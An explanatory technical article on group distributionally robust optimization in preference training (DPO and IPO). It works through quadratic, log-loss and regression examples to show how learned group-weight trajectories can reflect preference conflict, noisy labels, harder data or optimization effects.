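# Reading learned group-weight trajectories as a diagnostic of preference conflict

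## What are learned group weights, and what is being read from them?

The last stage of training a language model usually uses human preferences. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to produce the kind they chose. These people come from different countries, age groups or company teams and don't all choose the same way, but one model has to answer everyone. Some training methods handle this by learning a *group weight* for each group, a non-negative number that multiplies the group's loss (the quantity training tries to reduce). The weights sum to one across the groups. When the model does poorly on a group's preferences, that group's weight rises and its examples count for more in the next training steps.

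The weights recorded over a training run form a *weight trajectory*. In some runs nearly all the weight ends on one group, which is called collapse. In others the weights rise and fall repeatedly without settling, which is called oscillation. When the groups are groups of people, either pattern may reflect preference conflict, meaning that the groups want different responses to the same prompts and no single model can be best for all of them. But either pattern can also have other causes, because the update rule uses only the groups' losses, and a group's loss can stay high for reasons unrelated to what any other group wants.

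### From comparisons to a training loss

Preference data is a list of triples: a prompt x, the response y_w that an annotator preferred, and the response y_l that lost. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns such choices into probabilities. It supposes that each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that

P(y₁ beats y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / (exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

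where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. Equal rewards make the choice a coin flip, and a reward gap of 2 makes the better response win about 88% of the time.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward model to the comparisons. It then trains the language model, or policy, to earn a high reward, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. The penalized problem has a known best policy for any given reward, and they solved that relation backwards, for the reward. The reward comes out as β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences in reward, so the extra term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over the data:

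loss = −log σ(β h), with h = log(π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)).

The margin h measures how much more the policy favours the winner over the loser than the reference model does, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Training normally starts from the reference model, where h = 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. Every group therefore starts with the same DPO loss, whatever its preferences, and the groups' losses can differ only once the policy changes. Identity preference optimization (IPO) replaces the logistic loss with a squared one, (h − 1/(2β))², which pulls the margin toward 1/(2β), whereas DPO keeps pushing it up.

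### How an average neglects a minority

Ordinary training minimizes the loss averaged over all the comparisons. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model trained on a mixed population fits the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. Suppose 80% of the feedback comes from a group that picks response A over response B nine times in ten, and 20% from a group that picks B nine times in ten. The probability of A being preferred in the mixture is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A model that fits this mixture perfectly has a log loss of 0.41 on the majority and 1.24 on the minority, whereas a separate model for each group could achieve 0.33. The average loss of 0.57 does not show how much worse the shared model fits the minority.

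A good fit to the aggregate can hide even worse errors about individual groups. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which two groups of equal size choose an option with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and a model predicts 0.2 for the first group and 0.8 for the second. The model's population average matches the true average of 0.5, but its prediction for each group is off by 0.6.

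Chakraborty and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error in a group's reward. The bound grows as the group's preferences differ more from those of other groups and as its share of the population shrinks. They measure the difference by total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. In their experiment on film reviews, the majority wanted positive sentiment and the minority wanted short text. After standard RLHF with a single reward, the model wrote very positive text and ignored length.

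In that experiment, though, the two groups' favourite responses were compatible. The majority hardly cared about length and the minority hardly cared about sentiment, so a short, glowing review would have pleased both. The groups would still rank a long positive review and a short negative one differently, and a pairwise loss would register that difference. An average can therefore neglect a minority even when the majority would have given up little to satisfy it.

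### Minimizing the loss of the worst-off group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) changes the target from the average to the group with the highest loss. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, wrote the problem as

minimize over θ the maximum over q in Δ of q₁L₁(θ) + … + q_mL_m(θ).

Here θ is the model's parameters, L_g(θ) is the average loss on group g, and Δ is the simplex, the set of weight vectors q whose entries are non-negative and sum to one.

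For a fixed model, the inner maximum is the loss of the worst-off group, because a weighted average can never exceed its largest term and equals that term when it has all the weight. If two groups tie for worst, every split of the weight between them gives the same value, so the maximum does not determine the weights. In the example with responses A and B, group DRO would settle on a probability of 0.5 for A, where both groups have a loss of 0.69. This greatly reduces the minority's loss but increases the majority's.

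Sagawa and colleagues wanted to train classifiers that do not rely on misleading shortcuts; they were not studying human preferences. For one dataset, Waterbirds, they pasted photographs of birds onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land, and a classifier that relied on the background would get those wrong. Each group in this dataset is a combination of bird type and background. The algorithm learns weights for these groups even though they do not represent anyone's preferences.

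### How the weights move

An optimizer could simply jump to whichever group is worst at each step. Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of that sort unstable in some settings, and theirs shifts the weights gradually. Each step goes as follows:

1. Pick a group g uniformly at random and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the current model's loss ℓ on the example and multiply the group's weight q_g by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is the weight step size.
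3. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Take a gradient step on the model, scaled by the new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

The arithmetic is clearest in a full-information version, which updates every group's weight at once from its average loss. In an example with two groups, each starts with a weight of 0.5, their losses are 0.60 and 0.70, and the weight step size is 0.5. The unnormalized weights are then 0.5 × e^0.30 = 0.675 and 0.5 × e^0.35 = 0.710. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of about 0.4875 and 0.5125.

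One such step barely shows on a plot, but the steps accumulate. From a uniform start, the logarithm of the ratio q₂/q₁ after T updates equals the weight step size times the sum of the gaps L₂ − L₁ over those updates, so a weight trajectory is in effect a running total of loss gaps. If the gap stayed at 0.10, the second group would hold 95% of the weight after 60 updates, whatever the cause of the gap.

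The sampled algorithm reaches the same weights, but they fluctuate more along the way. If the first draw comes from the group with the loss of 0.60, that group's weight jumps to 0.574, even though it has the lower loss. If the other group is drawn next and the losses haven't changed, the weights become 0.4875 and 0.5125, as before. Any raw trajectory therefore partly reflects the order of the draws. Sagawa and colleagues use minibatches in practice.

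They also proved that when the losses are convex, the average of the models along the run approaches the best attainable worst-group loss, with an expected error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. Neural networks have non-convex losses, so the theorem does not cover them. Even in the convex case, it concerns the averaged model and implies little about the shape of the weight curves.

### The version for preferences

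*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to preference data. It uses each group's DPO loss as L_g, which gives group-robust DPO. Using the IPO loss instead gives group-robust IPO.

Their algorithm for the DPO loss samples differently. A group comes up with probability N_g/N, where N_g is the number of its comparisons and N the total, so large groups come up more often. To compensate, the algorithm multiplies the loss by N/N_g in both updates:

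q_g ← q_g exp(η_q (N/N_g) ℓ), then renormalize, then θ ← θ − η_θ q_g (N/N_g) ∇ℓ.

On average the two factors cancel, since (N_g/N) × (N/N_g) × L_g = L_g, and a group's size alone does not change the expected push on its weight. It does change the individual steps. In the survey data that Ramesh and colleagues used, China supplied 309 of 2,539 items and Japan 712. The factor would be about 8.2 for China and 3.6 for Japan, so China's weight would get its push less often and in larger jumps. (Their printed algorithm gives the loss as log σ(βh), without the minus sign. The minus sign has to be there, or a badly served group would lose weight.)

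Whether the model's input identifies the group matters more for interpreting the weights. Ramesh and colleagues add the group's identity to the prompt; their survey prompts ask for the opinion of people in a named country. This produces a group-conditioned policy, which can in principle give one answer for Nigeria and another for Japan. Sagawa and colleagues' classifiers don't receive the group's identity. When the prompt names the group, two groups can disagree about everything without competing for the same response, so a high weight probably has a source other than that competition.

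*TPO* (2026) restates group DRO for DPO data and notes that robust RLHF has adopted it. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) criticizes group-robust DPO for concentrating its updates on the single worst group, and uses a different rule that keeps every group's weight above zero.

### Candidate readings of a trajectory

Two published papers explain their weight curves without appealing to conflict. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained a model on mathematics problems for accuracy, conciseness and clarity, with a learned weight on each objective. The weight on conciseness soon settled near 0.2 while the weight on accuracy kept growing, which they considered consistent with their view that accuracy was the harder objective. Their weights follow gradients rather than losses, so their method is related to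 group DRO but differs from it. Ramesh and colleagues attributed the high weights of some groups in their survey experiment to the base model's poor initial performance on them. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which proposes another reweighting method, describes the groups these methods target as persistently harder, noisier, rarer or less well served by average-case training. Any of these could raise a weight, so each explanation must be defined precisely enough for an experiment to contradict it.

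Preference conflict means that groups want different responses to the same prompts, and that no shared model serves every group as well as a model of its own would. One can test for this by training a separate model for each group and comparing the shared model with them. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) made this comparison for objectives rather than groups in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*. They trained reward models on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both, and the combined models often did worse than the specialized ones. A shared model can also do worse because it is too small, so worse performance is evidence of conflict only if the groups answered the same prompts differently. Ramesh and colleagues also propose treating topics with separate prompts as groups. Those groups have no prompts in common, so they cannot conflict in this sense.

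The second candidate is poor data, meaning recorded labels that differ from what the annotators would choose on a careful second look. Unless the model memorizes its training set, wrong labels keep a group's loss high even when the model trains on that group alone. *Focus on the Common Good* (2021) gives a small demonstration with groups of 450, 450 and 100 examples, in which a random 20% of the first group's labels were wrong. Group DRO ended up training only on that group. In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), group DRO's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds falls from 90.6% with clean labels to 52.2% under 30% label noise.

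Harder data has reliable labels that the model is slow to fit. Unlike with noisy data, more training, more examples or a larger model should reduce the loss when a model is trained on that group alone. This distinction is less clear in preference data than in bird photographs. Ramesh and colleagues point out that pairs of responses far apart in reward are easier to learn. Under Bradley-Terry, choices between responses with nearly equal rewards are also nearly random, and training can't remove the loss caused by that randomness. It seems best to call a group hard only to the extent that its loss could still fall.

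The last possible explanation is an optimization fault, a pattern in the weights that comes from the training procedure and can appear even when nothing is wrong with the data. One can test for this by keeping the data fixed and changing the random seed, the weight step size or the way groups are sampled. If the collapse or oscillation goes away, it did not reflect a property of the groups. If it persists, it could still come from noisy labels or hard examples rather than conflict, because their effects also survive a change of seed. Several explanations can be true at once, and in real preference data a mixture is the most likely case.

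### Disagreement inside a group

Conflict here means disagreement between groups, but people within a group also disagree, and that alone raises the group's loss. *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) treats a group's preferences as a distribution and finds that DPO tends to skew toward the dominant ones.

Group DRO's weights can collapse completely onto one group even when the majorities of both groups prefer the same response and differ only in size. For example, if one group prefers response A by 90 to 10 and another by 60 to 40, the lowest log loss any model can reach is 0.33 on the first group and 0.67 on the second. A shared model that gives A a probability of 0.6 is the best possible for the second group and has a loss of 0.55 on the first. The second group still has the higher loss, so group DRO stops there with all the weight on that group.

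Measures of annotator agreement can distinguish a divided group from conflict between groups, and they need no training run. *GRASP* (2023), a framework for analysing disagreement, compares in-group cohesion (how far the raters in a group agree among themselves) with cross-group cohesion (how far they agree with raters outside it). Conflict between groups should produce high in-group cohesion and low cross-group cohesion, whereas a divided group has low in-group cohesion.

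Low in-group cohesion can mean either that a group is divided or that its labels are noisy, since a 60 to 40 record could equally come from a unanimous group with 40% of its labels flipped at random. Asking the same person the same question twice helps distinguish the two, because people in a divided group should mostly repeat their answers, while careless annotators will not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes using an annotator inconsistency ratio to check whether recorded preferences are valid, and reports that the ratio varies across domains. If it also varies across groups, group DRO may shift weight to the group with the least reliable annotators.

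## What do settled weights say about conflict between groups?

Suppose a group DRO run has solved the minimax problem exactly and its weights have stopped changing. Real runs may never get this far, but this is the best case for treating the weights as evidence, because sampling noise and unfinished training no longer affect them. Even then, we can learn less about the groups from the weights than the plot seems to suggest.

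### Two conditions at an exact solution

At the final parameters θ*, the final weights q* maximize q₁L₁(θ*) + … + q_mL_m(θ*), so only groups tied for the highest loss can have positive weight.

The parameters, in turn, minimize the same sum with the weights held at q*, so its gradient is zero:

q₁*∇L₁(θ*) + … + q_m*∇L_m(θ*) = 0.

A worked example in *A Unified Study of Necessary and Sufficient Optimality Conditions* (2020) gives the geometry behind this. The maximum of several functions has a kink where some of them tie. At that point it has a set of generalized gradients, called the subdifferential, which consists of all weighted averages of the tied functions' gradients. At an unconstrained minimum this set must contain zero, and the group weights are the averaging weights that produce that zero.

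If several groups share the weight and their gradients are not zero, no direction d lowers all their losses to first order. Such a direction would make every inner product ∇L_g·d negative, and so their weighted sum, which the gradient condition fixes at zero. When we take the inner product of the condition with one group's gradient, that group's own term is positive, so at least one other term must be negative. Each group is therefore in gradient conflict with at least one other, meaning that a small step along one group's downhill direction raises the other's loss. With just two groups, the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, and the group with the smaller weight has the steeper loss.

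Shared weight thus proves that the groups face a local trade-off, but not that their preferences conflict. A model with too few parameters can face such a trade-off even when the two groups answered entirely different prompts. The proof also covers only small steps from θ*, so some distant setting of the parameters might serve every group better.

We can conclude even less when one group has full weight. The gradient condition then reduces to ∇L_g(θ*) = 0 for that group, and the other groups' gradients could point anywhere because their weights are zero. If the problem is convex, the group with full weight has at least reached its own lowest loss, but without convexity it may not have. An example in *A Unified Study of Necessary and Sufficient Optimality Conditions*, with its constraints dropped, has three functions that are equal at the origin, where their gradients are (4, −1), (1, −1)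 and (0, 0). Full weight on the third function therefore satisfies both the tie condition and the gradient condition. But that function is cos x₂ − 1, which is at its maximum there, and moving to (−0.1, 0.1) lowers all three.

When every group's loss and gradient are close to zero, any weights approximately satisfy both conditions. The multiplicative update then barely changes the weights, so they stay roughly where they were when the losses approached zero. Sagawa and colleagues, for example, trained networks with standard regularization until they fitted almost all the training data. Under group DRO, training accuracy on the worst group was at least 99% on each of their three datasets. Flat weights late in such a run are a sign of memorization. The losses cannot all approach zero if groups label the same pair of responses in opposite ways, unless the prompt names the group.

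### A worked example with two groups

Let the model have a single parameter x, and give the groups the losses

L₁ = (x − a)² and L₂ = (x + a)² + c, with a and c not negative.

The first group wants x = a and the second wants x = −a, so their preferences are 2a apart. A group's *loss floor* is the lowest loss it could reach if the model were trained for that group alone. The first group's floor is 0 and the second's is c. Wrong labels are one possible reason for the second group's higher floor.

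If both groups carry weight, their losses are equal. Since L₂ − L₁ = 4ax + c, this happens at x = −c/(4a). The gradient condition, q₁(x − a) + q₂(x + a) = 0, gives x = a(2q₁ − 1). Putting the two together,

q₁ = 1/2 − c/(8a²).

As c grows, the solution moves toward the second group's favourite, reaching it at c = 4a². For all c ≥ 4a², q₁ is zero.

The weights can be compared with how much sharing a model raises each group's loss. A group's *excess loss* is its current loss minus its loss floor. The *minimum worst-group excess* is the lowest that any shared model can bring the largest excess loss among the groups. It is zero when one model can serve every group as well as that group's own model would. In this example it equals a² at x = 0 and does not depend on c.

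| a | c | Weights (first, second) | Solution x | Excess losses (first, second) | Minimum worst-group excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.25, 0.75 | −0.5 | 2.25, 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0, 1 | −1 | 4, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | 0.25, 0.75 | −1 | 9, 1 | 4 |
| 0 | 2 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

With c = 0, the settled weights are equal however far apart the groups are. If the model also starts at x = 0, the two losses never differ and the trajectory is flat, even though neither group gets what it wants. The weights collapse both when the groups want different things (a = 1, c = 4) and when they want the same thing (a = 0, c = 2). Weights of 0.25 and 0.75 can occur when the minimum worst-group excess is 1 or when it is 4.

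The table also shows that a high weight marks a group with a high loss, which may not be the group that gives up most by sharing a model. At a = 1 and c = 2, the group with the small weight has nine times the excess loss of the other. At c = 4, it has no weight and all of the excess loss, while the other group gets the model it would have chosen for itself.

Squared losses may look like a convenience, but IPO produces them. Suppose that all members of a group compare the same two responses, A and B, and that a share p prefers A. Write h for the margin of A over B and m for the IPO target 1/(2β). The group's average loss is

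p(h − m)² + (1 − p)(h + m)² = (h − (2p − 1)m)² + 4p(1 − p)m².

The first term pulls the margin toward a value set by the group's majority, and the last term is a floor that is highest when the group is evenly split. For two groups with shares p₁ > p₂, the first group's solution weight is (0.5 − p₂)/(p₁ − p₂), clipped to between 0 and 1. The DPO loss gives the same formula.

On a single comparison, both groups carry weight exactly when their majorities disagree. When the majorities agree, all the weight goes to the more divided group, as in the earlier case of a 90 to 10 group and a 60 to 40 group. The weights don't track the size of the disagreement. Groups split 90 to 10 and 10 to 90 get equal weights, and so do groups split 55 to 45 and 45 to 55, even though the excess DPO loss at the solution is about 0.37 per group in the first case and 0.005 in the second. The rule about majorities fails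 on a full dataset, because a group's loss is then an average over many prompts. A high loss floor on some of those prompts can add to c without any change in preferences on the contested pair.

Weak conflict is also a problem, because groups that nearly agree can end up with almost any weights, including lopsided ones. In the quadratic example, the best model for fixed weights has a weighted loss of 4a²q₁q₂ + cq₂, and the solution weights maximize this loss. A weight that is off by δ falls short of the maximum by only 4a²δ². If an algorithm stops within 0.01 of the maximum, the weight is within 0.05 of the solution when a = 1. When a = 0.1 and c = 0, it can be off by as much as 0.5, which allows every possible value.

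### Settled weights in a regression

Linear regression is well suited to observing these conditions in real data, because each weighted problem can be solved exactly. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021) alternates between fitting the regression that minimizes the current weighted error and updating the group weights with the same exponential rule as group DRO. The final predictor draws at random from the models of all the rounds.

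One dataset, Communities and Crime, covers 1,594 US communities, grouped by plurality race. The task is to predict violent crime relative to population. Communities with a Black plurality began with the largest mean squared error, which the paper gives as 0.3 (possibly a misprint for 0.03), and their weight rose. Communities with a white plurality began with the smallest, 0.005, and their weight fell. By the end, three groups were nearly tied for the highest error, at just under 0.02, and the white-plurality communities were slightly below them. During training, the highest group error fell gradually while the average error over all communities rose.

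The loss condition predicts the tie among three groups. In an exact solution, the white-plurality communities would have no weight, since their error is below the maximum. The change also raised their error from 0.005 to nearly the level of the other groups. Similarly, the first group in the quadratic example loses weight while its excess loss grows.

The regression includes the group labels among its features, so it can shift its predictions up or down for each group, but it has to use the same coefficients for everything else. Coefficients that fit one kind of community well fit another less well. An exact solution with weight on several groups would prove that this trade-off exists, but it would be a mistake to infer that the communities want different things, because the regression doesn't involve anyone's preferences.

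Diana and colleagues explain why such ties are common. When no model can reduce one group's error without increasing another's, minimax solutions generally equalize the highest errors of at least two groups. The exception is a group whose floor exceeds every other group's loss, as in the quadratic example when c is greater than 4a². Ties need not extend to all groups. On hourly bike rentals in Seoul, with the seasons as groups, the errors for winter and autumn stayed below the maximum. Forcing equal errors on all four seasons raised the errors for those two and lowered none.

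As with group DRO, the convergence guarantee applies to averages over the rounds, not to the last set of weights. With four groups and losses between 0 and 1, coming within 0.01 of the best worst-group loss takes about 6,900 rounds under the paper's bound. When Diana and colleagues use logistic regression for classification, they update the weights from the log loss but plot the share of wrong predictions, and groups tied on the log loss can differ on the plotted measure. Anyone comparing a plot of weights with a plot of losses should therefore look for ties in the loss used to update the weights. In preference training, this is the DPO or IPO loss rather than the win rate, which could differ between tied groups.

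### The weight as a shadow price

The solution weights are also the Lagrange multipliers in an equivalent form of the problem. Minimizing the worst-group loss is the same as choosing θ and a number t to minimize t, subject to L_g(θ) ≤ t for every group. The standard method attaches a multiplier λ_g to each constraint and minimizes t + Σ λ_g(L_g(θ) − t). Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero forces the multipliers to sum to one, as group weights must.

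In optimization, such a multiplier is a *shadow price*, the rate at which the best attainable value changes as its constraint tightens. Here, a group's weight is the rate at which the lowest attainable worst-group loss rises when someone adds a constant to that group's loss. In the quadratic example this value, while both groups carry weight, is

V = a² + c/2 + c²/(16a²),

and its derivative with respect to c is 1/2 + c/(8a²), which is exactly the second group's weight. At a = 1 and c = 2 the weight is 0.75, so adding 0.1 to c should raise V by about 0.075. The actual rise is from 2.25 to about 2.326, or 0.076. For larger changes the price is only a lower bound. Raising c from 2 to 6 adds 3.75 to the value, where the price alone would suggest 3.

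A settled weight of zero means that slightly raising that group's loss would not change the worst-group loss, though the group may still be dissatisfied. A high weight indicates only how much the group's loss affects the worst-group loss.

Sagawa and colleagues deliberately added a constant of this kind, C/√n_g, to each group's loss because small groups tend to overfit more. Here n_g is the group's size and C is a number they tuned. For the 56 Waterbirds images of waterbirds on land, C = 2 adds about 0.27. With no adjustment, that group did much worse on new images than on training images. At C = 2 the groups' accuracies were balanced, and worst-group test accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. At C = 4 the small groups did better and the large ones did worse. The photographs and labels were the same throughout, so changing C was enough to change which groups the training favoured.

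Scarcity can also raise a multiplier when the constraints apply to single examples. In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero, Hounie and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a team of AI agents would solve a coding task, with a limit on the loss of each example. The tasks came from two benchmarks, and examples from HumanEval, which had far fewer, received larger multipliers. Their theory explains that the optimum requires a certain total weight on each region of the data, so each example must carry more of it where examples are few. Group DRO averages the loss within each group, which removes this particular effect of size.

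That experiment also suggests that a trade-off in loss can have little effect on accuracy. With capped multipliers, loss on HumanEval fell by 11.2% and accuracy rose by 10.0%, relative to ordinary training. On the larger benchmark, MBPP, loss rose by 41.1%, but accuracy dropped by only 0.7%. Because weights follow losses, they would reflect the large rise in loss rather than the small drop in accuracy.

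### Why the price is less reliable for neural networks

Much of the argument so far depends on convexity. Sagawa and colleagues prove that in a convex problem, the group DRO solution also minimizes the average loss under some fixed weighting of the data. They also give a counterexample with a non-convex loss. The lowest achievable worst-case loss in that example is 0.6, but for every choice of fixed weights, the model that minimizes the weighted loss has a worst-case loss of 1.0.

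A made-up case with three models has the same structure. Model A gives the two groups losses of 0 and 1, model B gives them 1 and 0, and a compromise gives both 0.6. The compromise is the group DRO solution because it has the lowest worst-group loss. But no weights make its weighted loss the lowest, because it is always 0.6, while the better of A and B has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, reached when the weights are equal. The difference of 0.1 is the *duality gap*, which is zero in convex problems under mild conditions.

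In this case, a group's weight does not give the rate at which the lowest achievable worst-group loss changes as that group's loss changes. Adding 0.1 to the second group's loss raises the lowest achievable worst-group loss from 0.6 to 0.7, twice the increase that a weight of 0.5 predicts. Subtracting 0.1 leaves it at 0.6.

Part of this interpretation still holds when the duality gap is small. Boero, Nixon and Ribeiro (2026) show in *Learning Samples Importance* that when a constant is added to a group's loss, the new value is at least the old value plus the group's weight times the constant, minus the gap. This bound is informative only when the gap is smaller than the weight times the constant. With a weight of 0.75, a constant of 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, it guarantees only that the value will not fall by more than 0.025, which we already know because adding to a loss can't lower the maximum.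 In *Everywhere Learning*, Boero and colleagues bound the gap by how closely a single model can imitate averages of several models' predictions, assuming losses that are convex in the model's predictions. Larger networks should imitate these averages better, which would tighten the bound on the gap.

Even when the gap is closed and the multipliers are optimal, the multipliers may determine only an average of the losses of several near-optimal models if the problem is not convex. Rahimi, Pougkakiotis and Kalogerias (2026) show this in *Constrained Learning with Universally Learnable Concept Classes*, and also show that the model that training returns need not have those average losses. The example with A and B gives a sense of this. A coin flip between them has an expected loss of 0.5 for each group, but a team that deploys model A alone leaves the second group with a loss of 1. Diana and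 colleagues' random draw among models avoids this problem, but deploying a single checkpoint does not.

One can check a finished run for this kind of mismatch. The guarantee in *Everywhere Learning* holds for at least one model that minimizes the weighted loss, but not necessarily for all of them, and it includes an error term that one can compute after training. For group weights, the corresponding number is the highest group loss minus the weighted average of the group losses, which is zero at an exact solution. For model A with equal weights, it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, a clear sign that those weights do not describe that model. For the weights to describe a model, both this difference and the weighted gradient must be close to zero.

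There is some direct evidence that multipliers keep part of their meaning in a neural network. In *Learning Samples Importance*, Boero and colleagues trained an image classifier on MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits. They kept its parameters as small as possible, subject to the constraint that each image's correct digit beat every wrong one by a fixed margin. A second network learned to predict the constraints' multipliers from the image. The researchers then formed sets of unseen images with different average predicted multipliers, added each set's constraints and solved the problem again. The increase in parameter size from adding a set rose steadily with the set's average multiplier. For randomly chosen sets, the increase stayed nearly constant.

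This is good evidence for the order of large multipliers, but weaker evidence for the order of small ones. On unseen images, the predictions ranked a binding constraint above a non-binding one about 92% of the time, but their overall rank correlation with separately computed multipliers was only 0.28. Most MNIST constraints do not bind, so their multipliers are close to zero and hard to rank. When the researchers repeated the test on predicting the success of agent teams, costs again tended to rise with the multipliers, but less sharply.

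One image with a large multiplier was a seven that looked like a one, while a clear zero had small multipliers throughout. The seven's multiplier was large because the image was hard to classify, and there was no second group of annotators who wanted a different answer.

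## Can noisy labels produce the same weights as conflict?

Noisy labels can produce the same weights as conflict, sometimes to the third decimal place. A group with many wrong labels keeps a high loss even when its members want what everyone else wants, because no model can predict which labels are wrong. How closely the weights match those from conflict depends on the loss floor that the errors create.

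### The loss floor of a noisy group

Suppose everyone in a group prefers response A to response B, but a random 20% of the recorded labels are wrong. A model minimizes its average log loss on these labels by giving A a probability of 0.8. That loss is −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2, or about 0.50 nats (the unit of log loss when the logarithm is natural). A model that gives A a probability of 0.95 is closer to the group's actual preference but has a loss of 0.64. Even a few wrong labels raise the lowest possible average loss, to 0.20 when 5% are wrong and 0.33 when 10% are.

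This floor applies to new comparisons, since a model that memorizes its training labels can get below it on the training set.

A group that truly splits 80 to 20 has the same floor of 0.50, as does a group that splits 90 to 10 and has 12.5% of its labels wrong. The loss is identical in all three cases, at the floor and everywhere else, so it cannot be used to distinguish error from disagreement within a group. Labels may also split because the two responses are about equally good. *PLC-DPO* (2026), a method for noisy preference data, treats these uninformative pairs separately from flipped ones and notes that earlier noise-robust methods mostly consider only whether a pair is clean or flipped.

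### One pair of responses

Let a clean group and a noisy group both compare A with B. Write s for the model's score margin, so that the model gives A a probability of σ(s). In DPO, s is βh. Everyone in the clean group prefers A and all its labels are right, which gives it the loss

L_clean = log(1 + e^(−s)).

The noisy group has 20% wrong labels. If its members also prefer A, its loss is

L_noisy = 0.8 log(1 + e^(−s)) + 0.2 log(1 + e^s) = L_clean + 0.2s.

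For any positive margin, the noisy group has the higher loss. Group DRO therefore puts all the weight on that group and stops at s = log 4, where the model gives A a probability of 0.8. The clean group's loss would be lower at a probability near 1.

If the noisy group's members prefer B instead, its loss is L_clean + 0.8s. The two losses are now equal only at s = 0, where both are 0.69. The clean group's gradient there is −0.5 and the noisy group's is 0.3, so they cancel when the clean group has a weight of 0.375 and the noisy group has 0.625. Without the wrong labels, each weight would be 0.5.

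On a single pair, then, settled weights distinguish noisy labels from conflict, because the weight collapses onto one group when the groups agree and is shared when they oppose each other. The difference disappears with a second pair. Suppose both groups prefer the same response on both pairs, and the model can set the two margins independently. One group has 20% wrong labels on the first pair and none on the second, and the other has just over 13% wrong labels on the second pair and none on the first. The weights settle at 0.625 and 0.375, exactly as under opposition, even though the groups agree. This happens because high confidence on either pair helps the group whose labels there are clean and hurts the group whose labels are noisy.

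The early part of a trajectory is no more informative. In the single-pair example, suppose training starts from the reference model with equal group weights, and the model's learning rate is η. The first gradient step raises the margin by 0.4η if the groups agree, but by only 0.1η if they are opposed, because their gradients then partly cancel. Each unit of margin adds 0.2 to the loss gap between the groups under agreement and 0.8 under opposition. The gap after one step is therefore about 0.08η in both cases, so the noisy group's weight starts rising at the same rate whether its members want A or B.

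When two groups have equal weights, a small gradient step changes the gap between their losses by an amount proportional to the difference between their squared gradient lengths, however many parameters the model has. The gradients' directions don't affect this difference. All DPO losses start at log 2, so the first movement of the weights shows which group has the shorter gradient. Wrong labels shorten a group's gradient by cancelling part of it.

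### Subtracting the floor

This problem is well known in robust optimization. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, proved with a small example that minimizing the worst loss is sensitive to differences in noise. The task is to choose one number, either 0.3 or 0.6, to estimate the means of two distributions under squared loss. One distribution always produces 0.1. The other is a fair coin that produces 0 or 1, so its mean is 0.5 and even a perfect estimate has a loss of 0.25.

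| Estimate | Loss on the constant | Loss on the coin | Regret on the constant | Regret on the coin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |

Regret is their word for excess loss, measured here against the better of the two estimates. Minimizing the worst loss selects 0.6, because its worst loss is 0.26, compared with 0.29 for 0.3. The worst regret is then 0.21, whereas choosing 0.3 would reduce it to 0.03. The coin determines the choice even though its loss differs little between the two estimates.

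Restricting the choice to two numbers makes the example sharper, but the problem remains if any estimate is allowed. The example then becomes the earlier quadratic one with a = 0.2 and c = 0.25. Since c exceeds 4a² = 0.16, all the weight goes to the coin and the estimate settles at 0.5.

Agarwal and Zhang's remedy is to minimize the largest excess loss instead of the largest loss. The update multiplies a group's weight by exp(η_q(L_g − F_g)), where F_g is the group's loss floor. Subtracting the floor matters because the weights respond to the losses. If the weights were fixed, it would only shift the weighted sum by a constant. They showed that for bounded, reasonably smooth losses, a model trained on n examples has a largest excess loss within an error proportional to 1/√n of the minimum.

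On the single pair, the floor is 0 for the clean group and 0.50 for the noisy group. The remedy gives the following results, each with the clean group's figure first.

| | Both groups prefer A | Noisy group prefers B |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO weights | 0, 1 | 0.375, 0.625 |
| Excess losses under group DRO | 0.22, 0 | 0.69, 0.19 |
| Weights after subtracting floors | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.56, 0.44 |
| Probability of A after subtracting floors | 0.92 | 0.65 |
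| Minimum worst-group excess | 0.08 | 0.43 |

The remedy helps the clean group in both cases, and under agreement it removes the collapse. But the new weights are a poor guide to conflict, because they are similar in the two columns and slightly more lopsided when the groups agree. The last row distinguishes the cases better, with a value under opposition more than five times the value under agreement. In the example with two pairs and no disagreement, the minimum worst-group excess is about 0.06.

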